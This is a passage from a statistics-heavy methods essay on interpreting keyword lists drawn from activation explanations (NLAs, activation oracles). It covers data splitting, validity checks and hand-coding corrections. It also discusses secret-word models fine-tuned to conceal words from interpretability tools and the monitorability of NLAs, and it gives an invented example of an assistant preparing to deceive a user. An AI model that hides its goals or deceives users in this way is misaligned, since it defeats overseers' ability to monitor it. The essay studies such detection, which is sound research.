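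A stricter correction makes the exaggeration worse. With the Bonferroni threshold for 5,000 words, the estimate must be at least 2.21. The word passes less than 1% of the time, and when it does, it looks at least 4.6 times as frequent as in the reference corpus. A word that passes the stricter threshold is therefore more likely to differ in frequency, but the estimated size of the difference is less accurate. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) states that, for its one result that survived Bonferroni, survival concerns only the p-value, not the magnitude.

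More data reduces the exaggeration, because a word with a small standard error can make the list without being overestimated by chance. Words that barely made the list are most at risk of exaggeration.

### Discovering words on one half, measuring them on the other

The usual solution is to choose the words using one part of the data and score them on another. The luck that helped a word reach the top in the first part doesn't carry over to the second, so its score there equals its true score on average.

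Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) explain in *How to make causal inferences using texts* why social scientists need this when they derive categories from the same texts in which they measure an effect. One reason is overfitting, because people are good at finding a plausible story for a pattern in text, even one that arose from noise. A more basic problem is that if researchers derive the categories from the texts, the quantity they estimate can depend on who happened to get the treatment. In the paper's imaginary experiment, two of four people are treated. The first two people would write about candidates' morals if treated and taxes if not. The other two would write about polarization if treated and immigration if not. Four of the six possible treatment assignments produce texts on all four topics, while the other two produce texts on only two topics.

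A different sample of transcripts would put different words in a keyword list's top ten, so "the average lift of the top ten words" has no definite meaning until someone chooses which words are on the list.

Egami and colleagues recommend dividing the texts in half at random by default, though with a very large collection of consumer complaints they used 10% for discovery and 90% for estimation. They insist on setting the estimation half aside before any analysis, including preprocessing, and using it only once. The discovery half can therefore also serve as the pilot sample for choosing stop words, frequency limits and matching rules. The split should be between transcripts, or between models if the claim is about models, because if explanations of one transcript were in both halves, the chance features of that transcript would appear in both.

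Following the rule can mean repeating an experiment. In a survey experiment on attitudes to immigration, Egami and colleagues sorted topics under three labels they had chosen in advance: prison, deportation and permission to stay. When they looked at the estimation half, they found that some labels were wrong. Relabelling would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with 1,094 new respondents. Two team members labelled the topics independently before looking at the new estimation half.

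Modarressi and colleagues allow people to drop, change or add themes after a language model has proposed them, as long as nobody has seen the held-out half of the data. They suggest that a third party keep that half until the researchers have committed to their themes. In their study of abstracts, the differences between groups were slightly larger in the half the model had used to derive the themes, as expected from mild overfitting.

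Splitting the data reduces precision, but the estimation half needs a correction only for the words selected in the discovery half. Suppose a word's frequency really differs from background, and the word would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 5,000 words half the time if the researcher used all the data. If nearly all the other words are background, it would reach the top ten in the discovery half about 60% of the time. It would then pass the threshold for ten words in the estimation half slightly more than 60% of the time, so it would pass both steps 37% of the time. In return, the estimated size of the difference is no longer exaggerated. The researcher can often avoid the loss of precision by running the explainer on new transcripts.

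*Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates, which works when both halves estimate the same quantity. Applying this to keywords by keeping only the words that make the list in both halves brings the exaggeration back, because each half has again selected the words it measures. Reporting only the words that are significant in the estimation half also brings it back. The report should include every word chosen in the discovery half, even those whose difference disappeared.

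### How stable the list is

Researchers can also repeat the analysis and check how often a word stays on the list. The usual measure is the selection frequency, the share of repetitions in which the word makes, say, the top ten. Depending on the claim, each repetition can use a bootstrap sample of transcripts, a new run of the explainer or a newly trained model.

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, chose keywords by how often they were selected across repeated training runs. They wanted to know which words a classifier uses to recognize kinds of web text, such as lyrics, news or how-to guides. They trained the classifier 100 times on different random splits of 38,760 texts. After each run, they computed how much each word contributed to each correct prediction and kept the top 20 words per text. They counted a word as stable if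 it was among the words kept in more than 70% of runs.

For informational descriptions, the ten words with the highest average scores included "lollies", "verdant" and "exaggerating". Nine of the ten appeared in only one run and the tenth, "colin", in three. "Abstract", a sensible keyword for research papers and reports, appeared in 98% of runs but ranked only 45th by score. To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average. Rare words probably rank high partly because they need only one high score to get a high average.

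No word passed for transcribed speech, which the classifier recognized poorly. The stable lists were not clearly better than those from a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier. The support vector machine's top 100 words had an average selection frequency of 92%, compared with 74% for the more complex classifier, and more of them were unique to one class, so the instability came largely from the method rather than the texts.

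Later work supports using several runs, but the evidence is thin. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) look for words that describe what an image classifier responds to. Their system adjusts a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that the classifier assigns to the chosen class. They ran it four times, took the final word from each run and excluded earlier words from later runs. For water birds, this gave "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". They compared words chosen this way with the most frequent words from a single run by using each set to sort images into subgroups and measuring the F1 score, which combines missed and false matches and is 1 for perfect sorting.

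| Words | F1, first class | F1, second class |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of four runs | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Five most frequent in one run | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Ten most frequent in one run | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The gain for the second class is considerable, but the comparison has no error bars, and the methods differ in more than the number of runs. The four-run method also used fewer words and didn't allow repeats. Banning repeats makes it impossible to measure stability, because a word that would have been chosen every time can be chosen only once. The words also came from optimizing a prompt, so the result may not apply to sampled explanations.

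Stability across bootstrap samples is weaker evidence than it looks, because every sample is drawn from the same transcripts and tends to reproduce their chance patterns. If all 5,000 words are background, the top word in the real data will still be in the top ten of about a third of bootstrap samples. In a fresh set of transcripts, its chance of being in the top ten is 10 in 5,000, or 0.2%. Requiring a word to be in the top ten of at least 70% of bootstrap samples would exclude most such words, but requiring only 20% would not.

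Scaffold words can be perfectly stable. If the reference corpus contains too few chats, "structured" will be in the top ten in every repetition, and the result will replicate in the estimation half too.

### Words named in advance

A researcher who names "moon" before collecting any explanations runs one test and can use a significance threshold of 0.05. If the researcher instead finds "moon" by searching through 5,000 words, the threshold drops to 0.00001. Blasi Núñez and colleagues could name their words in advance because they had trained the models to conceal them.

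Predicting a word in advance also makes a negative result informative. If "moon" is no more frequent than its background rate in a large sample, the prediction has failed. When the list is instead the ten highest-scoring words found in the sample, "moon" may be missing only because ten other words scored higher.

But a fixed list misses any word that isn't on it, so Egami and colleagues reject fixing all categories in advance. Modarressi and colleagues warn that searching through word counts may require such heavy corrections that real differences go undetected. A discovered word should be treated as a hypothesis. Once it has passed a test on new transcripts, the evidence for it is as good as for a word named at the start. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) tests concepts that a sparse autoencoder learned from an outside collection of texts, and a keyword list from an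 earlier study could be used in the same way.

A study can use both approaches if the researcher divides the 5% between them beforehand. For example, five named words could share 2.5%, which gives each a threshold of 0.005, and the open vocabulary could share the other 2.5%. The researcher must choose the named words before reading the explanations, because picking "harbour" after reading a hundred of them is already a search of the open vocabulary.

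## Checking what a word means in context, with lessons from the social sciences

A word that passes a corrected test on new transcripts is more frequent in the target corpus than in the reference corpus, but a frequency test can't show what the word means there. Suppose "critical" passes for a set of chats about politics. The explanations could mention a critical tone towards the government, critical infrastructure or a critical edition of a speech, and only the first would suggest hostility.

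Social scientists have the same problem when they count words in speeches, news reports or letters to measure things like anger or pessimism. They call a measure valid if it measures what it is meant to.

### Kinds of validity

Four kinds of validity matter most for word counts. The table applies them to a count of words about testing, which a researcher might use to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested.

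| Kind | What it requires | How to check it here |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The measure looks sensible to someone who knows the subject | Read the word list |
| Semantic | The texts it counts express the concept | Read the explanations that contain the words |
| Convergent | It agrees with other measures of the same thing | Compare it with a grader or a probe |
| Predictive | It predicts something outside the texts | See whether the model behaves differently when the count is high |

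Face validity is the weakest kind of evidence, because a keyword list can look right and still match the wrong texts. Convergent evidence is useful only to the extent that the two measures are independent. A grader that mostly looks for the word "test" will agree with a count of "test" whatever the explanations mean. The language references in the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 show predictive validity, because they indicated the language of the reply before it began.

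In *Text as Data*, a guide for political scientists, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) argue that researchers must validate automated text methods for each new use. Every such method simplifies language, and how much this matters depends on the texts and the question, so good results in one study don't show that a method will work in another. By this standard, researchers would need to check a grader again before using it on a different explainer, even if it agreed well with hand labels for the first.

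Practice often falls short of this. *The Search for Solid Ground in Text as Data* (Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner, 2024) reviewed how social scientists validate measures computed from text. It found no shared standard for adequate validation, and practice varied widely from study to study.

### Company reports and a general dictionary

Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested the Harvard dictionary's list of negative words, which finance researchers had borrowed from psychology and sociology. The list has 2,005 entries, or 4,187 once they added inflected forms. They applied it to 50,115 annual reports that 8,341 US companies filed between 1994 and 2008, a total of about 2.5 billion words.

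By their classification, 73.8% of the hits came from words that are not typically negative in a financial report. "Tax", "costs", "capital" and "expense" were among the most frequent. "Vice" was also on the list, though in these reports it is usually part of the title "vice-president". The 73.8% depends on their judgement of what is negative in business, but few people would dispute that judgement for the words that contribute most to the figure.

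Some misclassified words only add noise. If they are equally common in two sets of reports, they make a real difference between the sets look smaller. For example, if 73.8% of hits are irrelevant and the truly negative words become twice as common, the total count rises by only 26%.

Other words create false differences between industries. "Mine" is the most common "negative" word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies, and in one mining company's 1999 report it made up over a quarter of the words counted as negative. "Cancer" is the tenth most common for drug companies. A researcher who found that negative language predicts low returns might therefore only have found that some industries did badly.

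To replace the dictionary, Loughran and McDonald went through every word that occurs in at least 5% of the reports and considered how companies most likely use it. Their list has 2,337 words, about half of which are also in the expanded Harvard list. They then tested predictive validity by correlating the share of a report's words that were on each list with the company's stock return, relative to the market, over the four days from the filing date. The correlation was −0.004 for the Harvard list and −0.021 for the new list. The second correlation is stronger, and distinguishable from zero in a sample this large, at least if the reports are independent, but it explains less than a tenth of a percent of the variation in returns.

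Weighting words by a version of tf-idf made the two lists perform similarly in general, because it reduces the influence of very common words like "costs". This weighting less obviously helps with rarer words like "mine".

A researcher who uses a ready-made list on explanations should sort its words by number of hits and check the top ones first. This takes little work, because a few words usually produce most of the hits. In the company reports, 30 of the 4,187 Harvard words produced 59% of the hits, and only five of those 30 were also on the new list. Loughran and McDonald also left out tables and exhibits, which contain a lot of template language. One standard exhibit, in which the chief executive certifies the report, includes "untrue" and "fraud" even if nothing is wrong. The habitual opening paragraph of an NLA explanation is similar, and counting hits with and without it would show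 how much it contributes.

Even a list made for the purpose can include doubtful words. "Critical" is on the new list and accounts for 1.63% of the list's hits in the section where managers discuss results. Many of these hits may be neutral, since US companies routinely describe their "critical accounting policies" there.

### Anger in pager messages

"Critical" had already caused a more serious error in a study of the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Emotional Timeline of September 11, 2001* (Back, Küfner and Egloff, 2010) analyzed pager messages that WikiLeaks had published. The data consisted of 573,000 records from over 85,000 pagers, with 6.4 million words, according to *Sadness, fear, anger*, the University of Mainz's press release about the study. The researchers counted words for sadness, anxiety and anger with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program with a word list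 for each emotion. They had expected a wave of sadness or fear, but found that anger rose continuously through the day.

Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched 280,074 of the text messages for each anger word and found 16,624 occurrences. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) were in nearly identical messages to a single pager. Each was a request to reboot a computer and contained the word "CRITICAL", which LIWC counts as an anger word. The original study had tried to exclude technical codes by counting only words that LIWC recognizes, but "critical" is one of those words.

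The reboot messages began at 11:42 a.m. and reached a steady rate of about 552 an hour by 3:30 p.m. Other traffic declined from the afternoon onwards, so the reboot messages made up a growing share of the total, reaching about 17% at the end. As a result, anger words per message rose steadily rather than in a single jump. The correlation between time and anger words per message was 0.84 with the reboot messages and 0.20 without them.

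In their reply, *Automatic or the people?*, Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011) accepted the criticism. Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, a magazine article, quotes them as saying that the messages "did distort our findings for anger" but not those for sadness or anxiety. They also pointed out that anger still increased strongly after the first attack. Pury's figures support this, with 0.019 anger words per message before the attack and 0.039 afterwards. Only the climb during the rest of the day disappeared, as the remaining correlation of 0.08 was not significant. Bit by Bit's *Dirty*, a textbook section on messy data, goes too far in stating that removing the messages completely eliminates the apparent increase.

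A cluster bootstrap over pagers would probably have given a warning, but not if a thousand pagers had received the same reboot message. Scaffold words in explanations are like a reboot message sent to a thousand pagers.

Reading the text would have revealed the problem in both cases. A random sample of ten anger hits has a 92% chance of including at least two reboot messages. *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*, a lesson for students, therefore advises them to look at the text as well as analyze it.

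Pury recommends treating each message as a unit, reading samples of every keyword in context and looking for false positives that repeat. For explanations, the researcher can print each hit with about ten words on either side, mix hits from the target and reference corpora, and hide which corpus each came from. With 50 random hits per word, a meaning that accounts for 5% of uses has a 92% chance of appearing at least once. These invented hits for "deception" show what to look for:

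| Context | What "deception" refers to |
|---|---|
| "essay on deception in Othello, formal register" | The subject of the text |
| "user suspects deception by an online seller" | Someone mentioned in the text |
| "assistant preparing a deception of the user" | The model under study |
| "no deception, cooperative answer expected" | Nothing, because the word is negated |

If the claim is that the model was considering whether to deceive someone, only the third hit supports it.

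To find repeated phrases, a researcher can replace names and numbers in these contexts with placeholders, group the contexts that are then nearly identical, and recalculate the word's score, counting each group once. The researcher should do this only for phrases that recur across unrelated activations, since repetition within one activation can be real evidence. If the score depends on how the researcher treats one group, the report should include both scores and an example of the phrase.

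### Intrusion tests

Researchers who read keywords in context check them one at a time. When they give a whole list a label, such as "deception", they also assume that the words belong together.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised a test of this for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a collection into topics. Each topic is a set of word probabilities, and researchers usually present it as a list of its most probable words, much like a keyword summary. In the word intrusion test, a reader sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out merely for being rare. For "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the five words have nothing in common, readers have to guess and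 are right about one time in six. The score of a topic is

precision = readers who pick the intruder / all readers

The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. Eight paid online workers judged each set of words. Topic models were usually compared by how much probability they assigned to documents left out of the fitting. By that standard the correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together, was generally the best of the three, but workers found its intruders least often. Across the models, those with better statistical fit tended to have lower precision.

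One topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight readers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's most probable words.

The comparison may be slightly biased against the correlated topic model. Chang and colleagues note that its topics can be closely related, and an intruder from a related topic is harder to spot. A low score can therefore result from two topics being similar, even if both are coherent.

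Human tests are slow and expensive, so topic-model researchers adopted an automatic substitute, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words u and w it is

NPMI(u, w) = log [ P(u, w) / (P(u) · P(w)) ] / [ −log P(u, w) ]

where P(u, w) is the probability that both occur in the same stretch of text in a reference corpus. It is a rescaled version of PMI, and a topic scores well if its top words often occur together. Early studies found that it agreed with human judgement.

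Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, asked whether this was still true for topic models built with neural networks. They examined forty papers that each claimed more coherent topics, and none had systematically asked people to judge them. When they compared one older and two neural models themselves, one model came out best on the automatic score, but not in human ratings or intrusion tests. For Wikipedia articles, one neural model's topics had an average NPMI of 0.256, compared with 0.156 for the older model. One of its highest-scoring topics was "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae". Such words score highly because they are rare outside texts on fungi, but many readers don't know them. The study supports Grimmer and Stewart's position, since a check that had worked for older models was no longer reliable for neural ones.

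Language models are now another possible substitute for human readers. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the intrusion test to features of sparse autoencoders. A judge sees five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that activates only other features, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Human judges averaged 64% on 105 features, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The human judges were the two researchers, so their scores may not be typical. Still, a researcher should establish a correlation like this before leaving the test to a model.

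For keyword lists, the procedure could look like this:

1. Take the five highest-scoring words from one list.
2. Add a word that scores highly on another list but not on this one, and that is about as common overall.
3. Shuffle the six words and show them to readers who don't know what the study is about.
4. Repeat with other lists and other intruders.
5. Compare the share of correct answers with one in six.

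Readers who were guessing would get eight or more of 24 judgements right only about 3.5% of the time. But each judgement should use a different set of words. Readers who see the same set tend to have trouble with the same word, as they did with "taxis", so their answers are not independent.

The test measures only whether a list is coherent. A list of "tone", "format", "register", "genre" and "structure" would pass easily because all five words describe texts. A list for the "moon" model with "moon" at the top and four unrelated words below it would fail, although it contains the right answer. An intrusion test is useful when a researcher wants to give a list a common label, but it provides little information about the individual words.

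A set of lists can also be coherent but interchangeable. If the lists for twenty secret-word models all consisted of words like "hint" and "clue", each would look sensible, but none would help tell the models apart. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) introduces Topic Word Mixing, a human task for assessing whether topics are distinct from each other.

Intrusion tests can also compare ways of choosing the words. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency* (2012) used one in a randomized experiment with paid online workers to compare topic summaries based on frequency alone with summaries based on both frequency and how exclusive a word is to the topic. The same design could compare keyword lists based on G² with lists based on the conservative log ratio.

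### Hand-coding a random sample

To find out how often a word count is wrong, someone has to decide for a random sample of explanations whether each expresses the concept. Two numbers summarize the result:

precision = correct hits / all hits

recall = correct hits / all explanations that express the concept

Precision is low if the words often mean something else, and recall is low if explanations often express the concept using different words. Precision here has a different meaning from the precision score of an intrusion test.

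Coding only the hits can't show how many relevant explanations the keyword count missed. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 explanations contain a word from a list about deception. A coder reads 100 random hits and finds that 70 are about deception, so precision is 70% and about 700 hits are correct. The coder then reads 300 random explanations from the other 9,000 and finds 6 that describe deception without using any word on the list. At that 2% rate, the list misses about 180 explanations, so recall is about 700 / 880, or 80%. This estimate is rough because it rests on six cases. The Wilson interval for 6 in 300 is about 0.9 to 4.3%, which puts recall between 64 and 89%, even before allowing for the uncertainty in precision.

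The coder shouldn't know which corpus an explanation comes from or which result the researcher hopes for. A second coder should work through at least part of the sample independently, from the same written instructions. Simple agreement between the two can be misleading if the concept is rare. If each finds deception in 5% of explanations, they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

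κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed 94% of the time, but κ is only 0.37. They probably need clearer instructions, or the concept may be too vague to count.

It is also important to code the target and reference corpora separately. If precision is 60% in one and 90% in the other, the word counts will differ even if the concept is equally common in both.

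### Correcting the count

Once a random sample has hand labels, a researcher can use them to correct the full count. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this when language models have labeled the documents. It shows that treating the models' labels as correct can cause substantial bias and misleading confidence intervals, even when 80 to 90% of them are right, because errors tend to be more common in some groups of documents than in others.

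Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a corrected value:

Ỹ = Ŷ + (R / π) · (Y − Ŷ)

Here Ŷ is the automatic label, for instance 1 if the explanation contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Y is the hand label, R is 1 if someone hand-coded the explanation and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of selecting it for hand-coding. If nobody coded the explanation, the automatic label stays as it is. If someone did, any error in the automatic label is multiplied by 1/π, because it also represents similar errors in explanations that nobody coded. R/π averages 1 over the random selection, so on average the automatic label cancels out and only Y remains. The method therefore needs no assumption about how accurate the automatic labels are.

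In the full version, Ŷ is a prediction that a statistical model makes from the cheap label and other information, and Ỹ can serve as the outcome in a regression. For a keyword count, the average of Ỹ is enough. In this invented example, the researcher hand-codes a random tenth of each corpus, so each error counts ten times:

| | Target | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Explanations that contain the word | 300 | 200 |
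| Hand-coded explanations | 100 | 100 |
| False hits among those | 12 | 2 |
| Misses among those | 2 | 2 |
| Corrected count | 300 + 10 · (2 − 12) = 200 | 200 + 10 · (2 − 2) = 200 |

The word has a lift of 1.5, but the concept is equally common in both corpora according to the corrected counts. False hits in the target corpus account for the whole difference, even though 86% of the labels there are correct.

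If the explanations are independent, the corrected rate of 20% has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points in the target and 2.3 in the reference. The 100 hand labels from each corpus alone would also give 20%, with a standard error of 4.0 points. The full count therefore improves precision a lot in the reference, where the word is a good indicator, but hardly at all in the target, where it isn't. If explanations share transcripts, the clustered standard error from earlier also applies, with Ỹ in place of the hit.

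The method requires correct hand labels and a known, nonzero probability π that each explanation is hand-coded. A researcher can code half of the keyword hits and a twentieth of the rest, as long as the formula uses the right π for each. If the researcher codes only the hits, π is zero for the rest, and the method can't correct for relevant explanations that the keyword missed.

Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model-made labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Conclusions were wrong for about one in three hypotheses with the best models, and for about half with small models. Wrong conclusions were more common when the true effect was small. Models that labelled more accurately led to fewer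 wrong conclusions, but even highly accurate ones did not eliminate them. The choice of model and prompt could change the result, so a researcher who tried several combinations could find one that supported almost any conclusion.

Baumann and colleagues also found that similar statistical corrections did little to reduce the total number of wrong conclusions, because they prevented false findings but caused real ones to be missed. This is consistent with the guarantee of design-based supervised learning, which concerns bias and the accuracy of confidence intervals, because an unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to be useful. In the example, the difference between the corpora has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a real difference of 5 points would be significant only about a fifth of the time. Hand-coding 400 explanations per corpus instead of 100 would reduce the standard error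 to 2.4 points. A better matching rule would also help, since fewer errors mean smaller corrections.

### Where explanations differ from human texts

Pury could solve the problem with the pager messages by separating the machine's messages from people's. AI explanations can't be separated this way because they all come from a machine, usually a single one. The company reports came from 8,341 firms, so no one firm's habits had much effect on the totals, but an explainer's habits affect every text in both corpora and don't average out.

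Word lists may also go out of date faster. Loughran and McDonald decided against a short list of the words that best predict returns, because managers who knew the list would avoid them. Training that rewards or penalizes particular words, as in the experiment that penalized wrong secret words, can unintentionally change an explainer's word choice in a similar way. A list validated on an explainer before such training needs to be checked again afterwards.

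Researchers can generate new explanations under controlled conditions, which isn't possible with most human texts, such as company annual reports. For example, to test whether "critical" refers to hostility, a researcher can write pairs of chats that differ only in whether the user is hostile or friendly, and run the explainer on both. If "critical" is equally common in both sets of explanations, it doesn't measure hostility, even if it seemed to when read in context.

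Managers write for people who read English, so a careful English reader is a good judge of what a report means. The biggest difference with an NLA is that its verbalizer is trained to write for the reconstructor, which could learn to associate a word with something other than its usual meaning. Even perfect agreement between coders would show only how people understand an explanation, not whether it is true of the activation.

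## Testing whether the explanations are true

Suppose the word "copyright" appears in most explanations of one conversation and in hardly any explanations of other conversations. It has a high lift, passes a corrected test on new transcripts, and readers agree on what it means, but the user may still have asked only about trademarks. Comparing explanations with each other, or with readers' understanding of them, can't reveal this mistake.

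### Identifying an activation and describing it correctly

If a word appears more often than its background rate, the explainer is responding to something in the activation. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reconstructor in an NLA needs only enough text to identify an activation, so successful reconstruction doesn't show that the text explains anything. For example, if an explainer wrote "copyright" for every trademark question, the wrong word would still help the reconstructor identify those activations.

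*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on one openly released NLA. To measure how well a text c fits an activation h, the paper ran the text through the reconstructor and compared the result with the activation:

fit(c, h) = cos( AR(c), h )

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. For each of 40 conversations, the paper compared the NLA's explanation of that conversation with explanations of eight other conversations. The right explanation fitted better in all 320 comparisons.

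The next test compared the right explanation with a copy in which a different language model had changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", leaving at least 96% of the wording the same. The original fitted better only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The test was lenient in that its score uses the activation itself, which a reader never sees, but strict in that it treated the NLA's original explanation as true. Some of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another, in which case neither version should have scored better. The sample was small (n = 35), but the contrast with 320 out of 320 is still large.

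### When every sample makes the same mistake

Twenty samples from one explainer come from the same weights, so they share the same errors. If the explainer writes "copyright" for an activation 90% of the time, the word will appear in about 18 of 20 samples, or about 1,800 of 2,000. The larger sample gives a better estimate of the 90%, but it doesn't show whether the user asked about copyright.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a systematic error of this kind. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words and then trained activation oracles on the activations of these secret-word models. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model might be expected to become good at finding "leaf". In fact it became worse. For models trained purely to give hints, the share of correct answers depended on where the oracle's training activations came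 from:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Hidden word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

When a model concealed both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

A linear probe could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance, so the information had not been lost. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the word became more probable again. The training had therefore changed how the oracle turns information into words. These oracles also often gave most of the probability to a single wrong word, so asking one twenty times could easily produce agreement on a wrong answer.

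The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, and the study covers only one base model. The result is still a reason to repeat important findings with an explainer trained on different activations.

### How well agreement predicts accuracy

Agreement between samples can be useful evidence, provided that someone has measured how often agreed answers are right. In their study of oracle confidence, Torrielli and colleagues did this with secret-word models. They compared five measures of confidence:

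- the probability of the answer that the oracle writes when it always picks the most probable token
- the share of the most common answer among twenty samples
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is
- the probability of the label "very high" when the oracle has to choose from five confidence labels
- the probability of the best candidate in a forced choice between the twenty possible words

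A confidence measure is calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

An oracle can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, an oracle that is right 40% of the time would have an ECE of zero if it gave every answer a confidence of 40%. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5. The table shows the range across four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle.

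| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Agreement over 20 samples, temperature 1 | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Number written by the oracle | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| Forced choice | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |

Agreement is the safest free-text method for someone who has no labelled examples, because each of the others had an ECE above 0.25 on at least one oracle. For Gemma-2-9B, though, the probability of the answer was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.177 for agreement. The written number is useless as a measure of confidence, since Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong.

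Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with whether an explanation is true. Gemma-2-9B was right 20 to 22% of the time at every temperature tested, but at 0.3 its samples agreed so often that the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.613, while at 1.75 it was 0.040. Torrielli and colleagues suggest choosing the temperature at which average agreement on a few labelled words equals accuracy on those words. Five labelled words were enough to bring the ECE close to its best value. Using ten samples per question instead of twenty preserved most of the benefit.

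It is less clear how well such tuning carries over to new words. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers fitted a standard correction to the probability of the answer. The remaining expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.018 when they fitted the correction on a random half of the data and tested it on the other half, but 0.128 when they fitted it on ten of the secret words and tested it on the other ten. Some words are much harder to find than others. With twenty samples, this oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. If 80% of an oracle's answers about an ordinary model are "harbour", nobody knows how likely that answer is to be right.

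Forced choice was more accurate than free text on all four oracles, and at least 90% of the more confident half of its answers were right. A researcher who already has a shortlist, perhaps from the discovery half of the data, can have an oracle score those words directly. The list should include plausible words that are known to be wrong, because forced choice always picks one of the words, even if all of them are wrong.

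Researchers can also use agreement to filter answers, discarding those that too few samples share. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per question on the secret-word task, where 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. When they kept only answers that at least 80% of the samples agreed on, 19.4% of the questions still had an answer, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. By these figures, the filter kept about 39% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones.

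The 94.3% applies only to this task. Suppose an oracle is right 5% of the time on a harder question, and the filter again keeps 39% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. Only about half of the kept answers would be right, because the oracle gives many more wrong answers than correct ones.

### Checking claims against the text

When an explanation of an ordinary activation makes a claim about the input, the claim can be checked against the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to study confabulation. They generated explanations of ordinary text with the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the claims that could be checked against the text, judge whether each was true, and record how specific it was.

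Claims about a text's theme, such as that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text, like "Sillok" for the passage on Korean history.

This is a problem for keyword lists because scores based on ratios favour specific words, so the words at the top of a list may be the ones most likely to be false. An analyst can check a word about the text with little effort by drawing a random sample of the explanations that contain it and looking up the claim in each source text. The list can then show the share of correct claims next to the word's score.

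Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether true claims recur. They explained the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim made at the final token. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. This makes sense because neighbouring activations share most of their context, so a fact about the text can influence all of them. A random invention is likely to change from one token to the next. But systematic errors and the explainer's habits also recur. Recurrence is informative only for words that don't recur just as often in explanations of other texts.

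The researchers also tried using the reconstructor to check facts. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge any single claim.

It isn't clear whether further training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with the same recipe and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. An index averaging the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96. The studies used different models, judges and definitions, so each result may hold for the NLAs it was based on.

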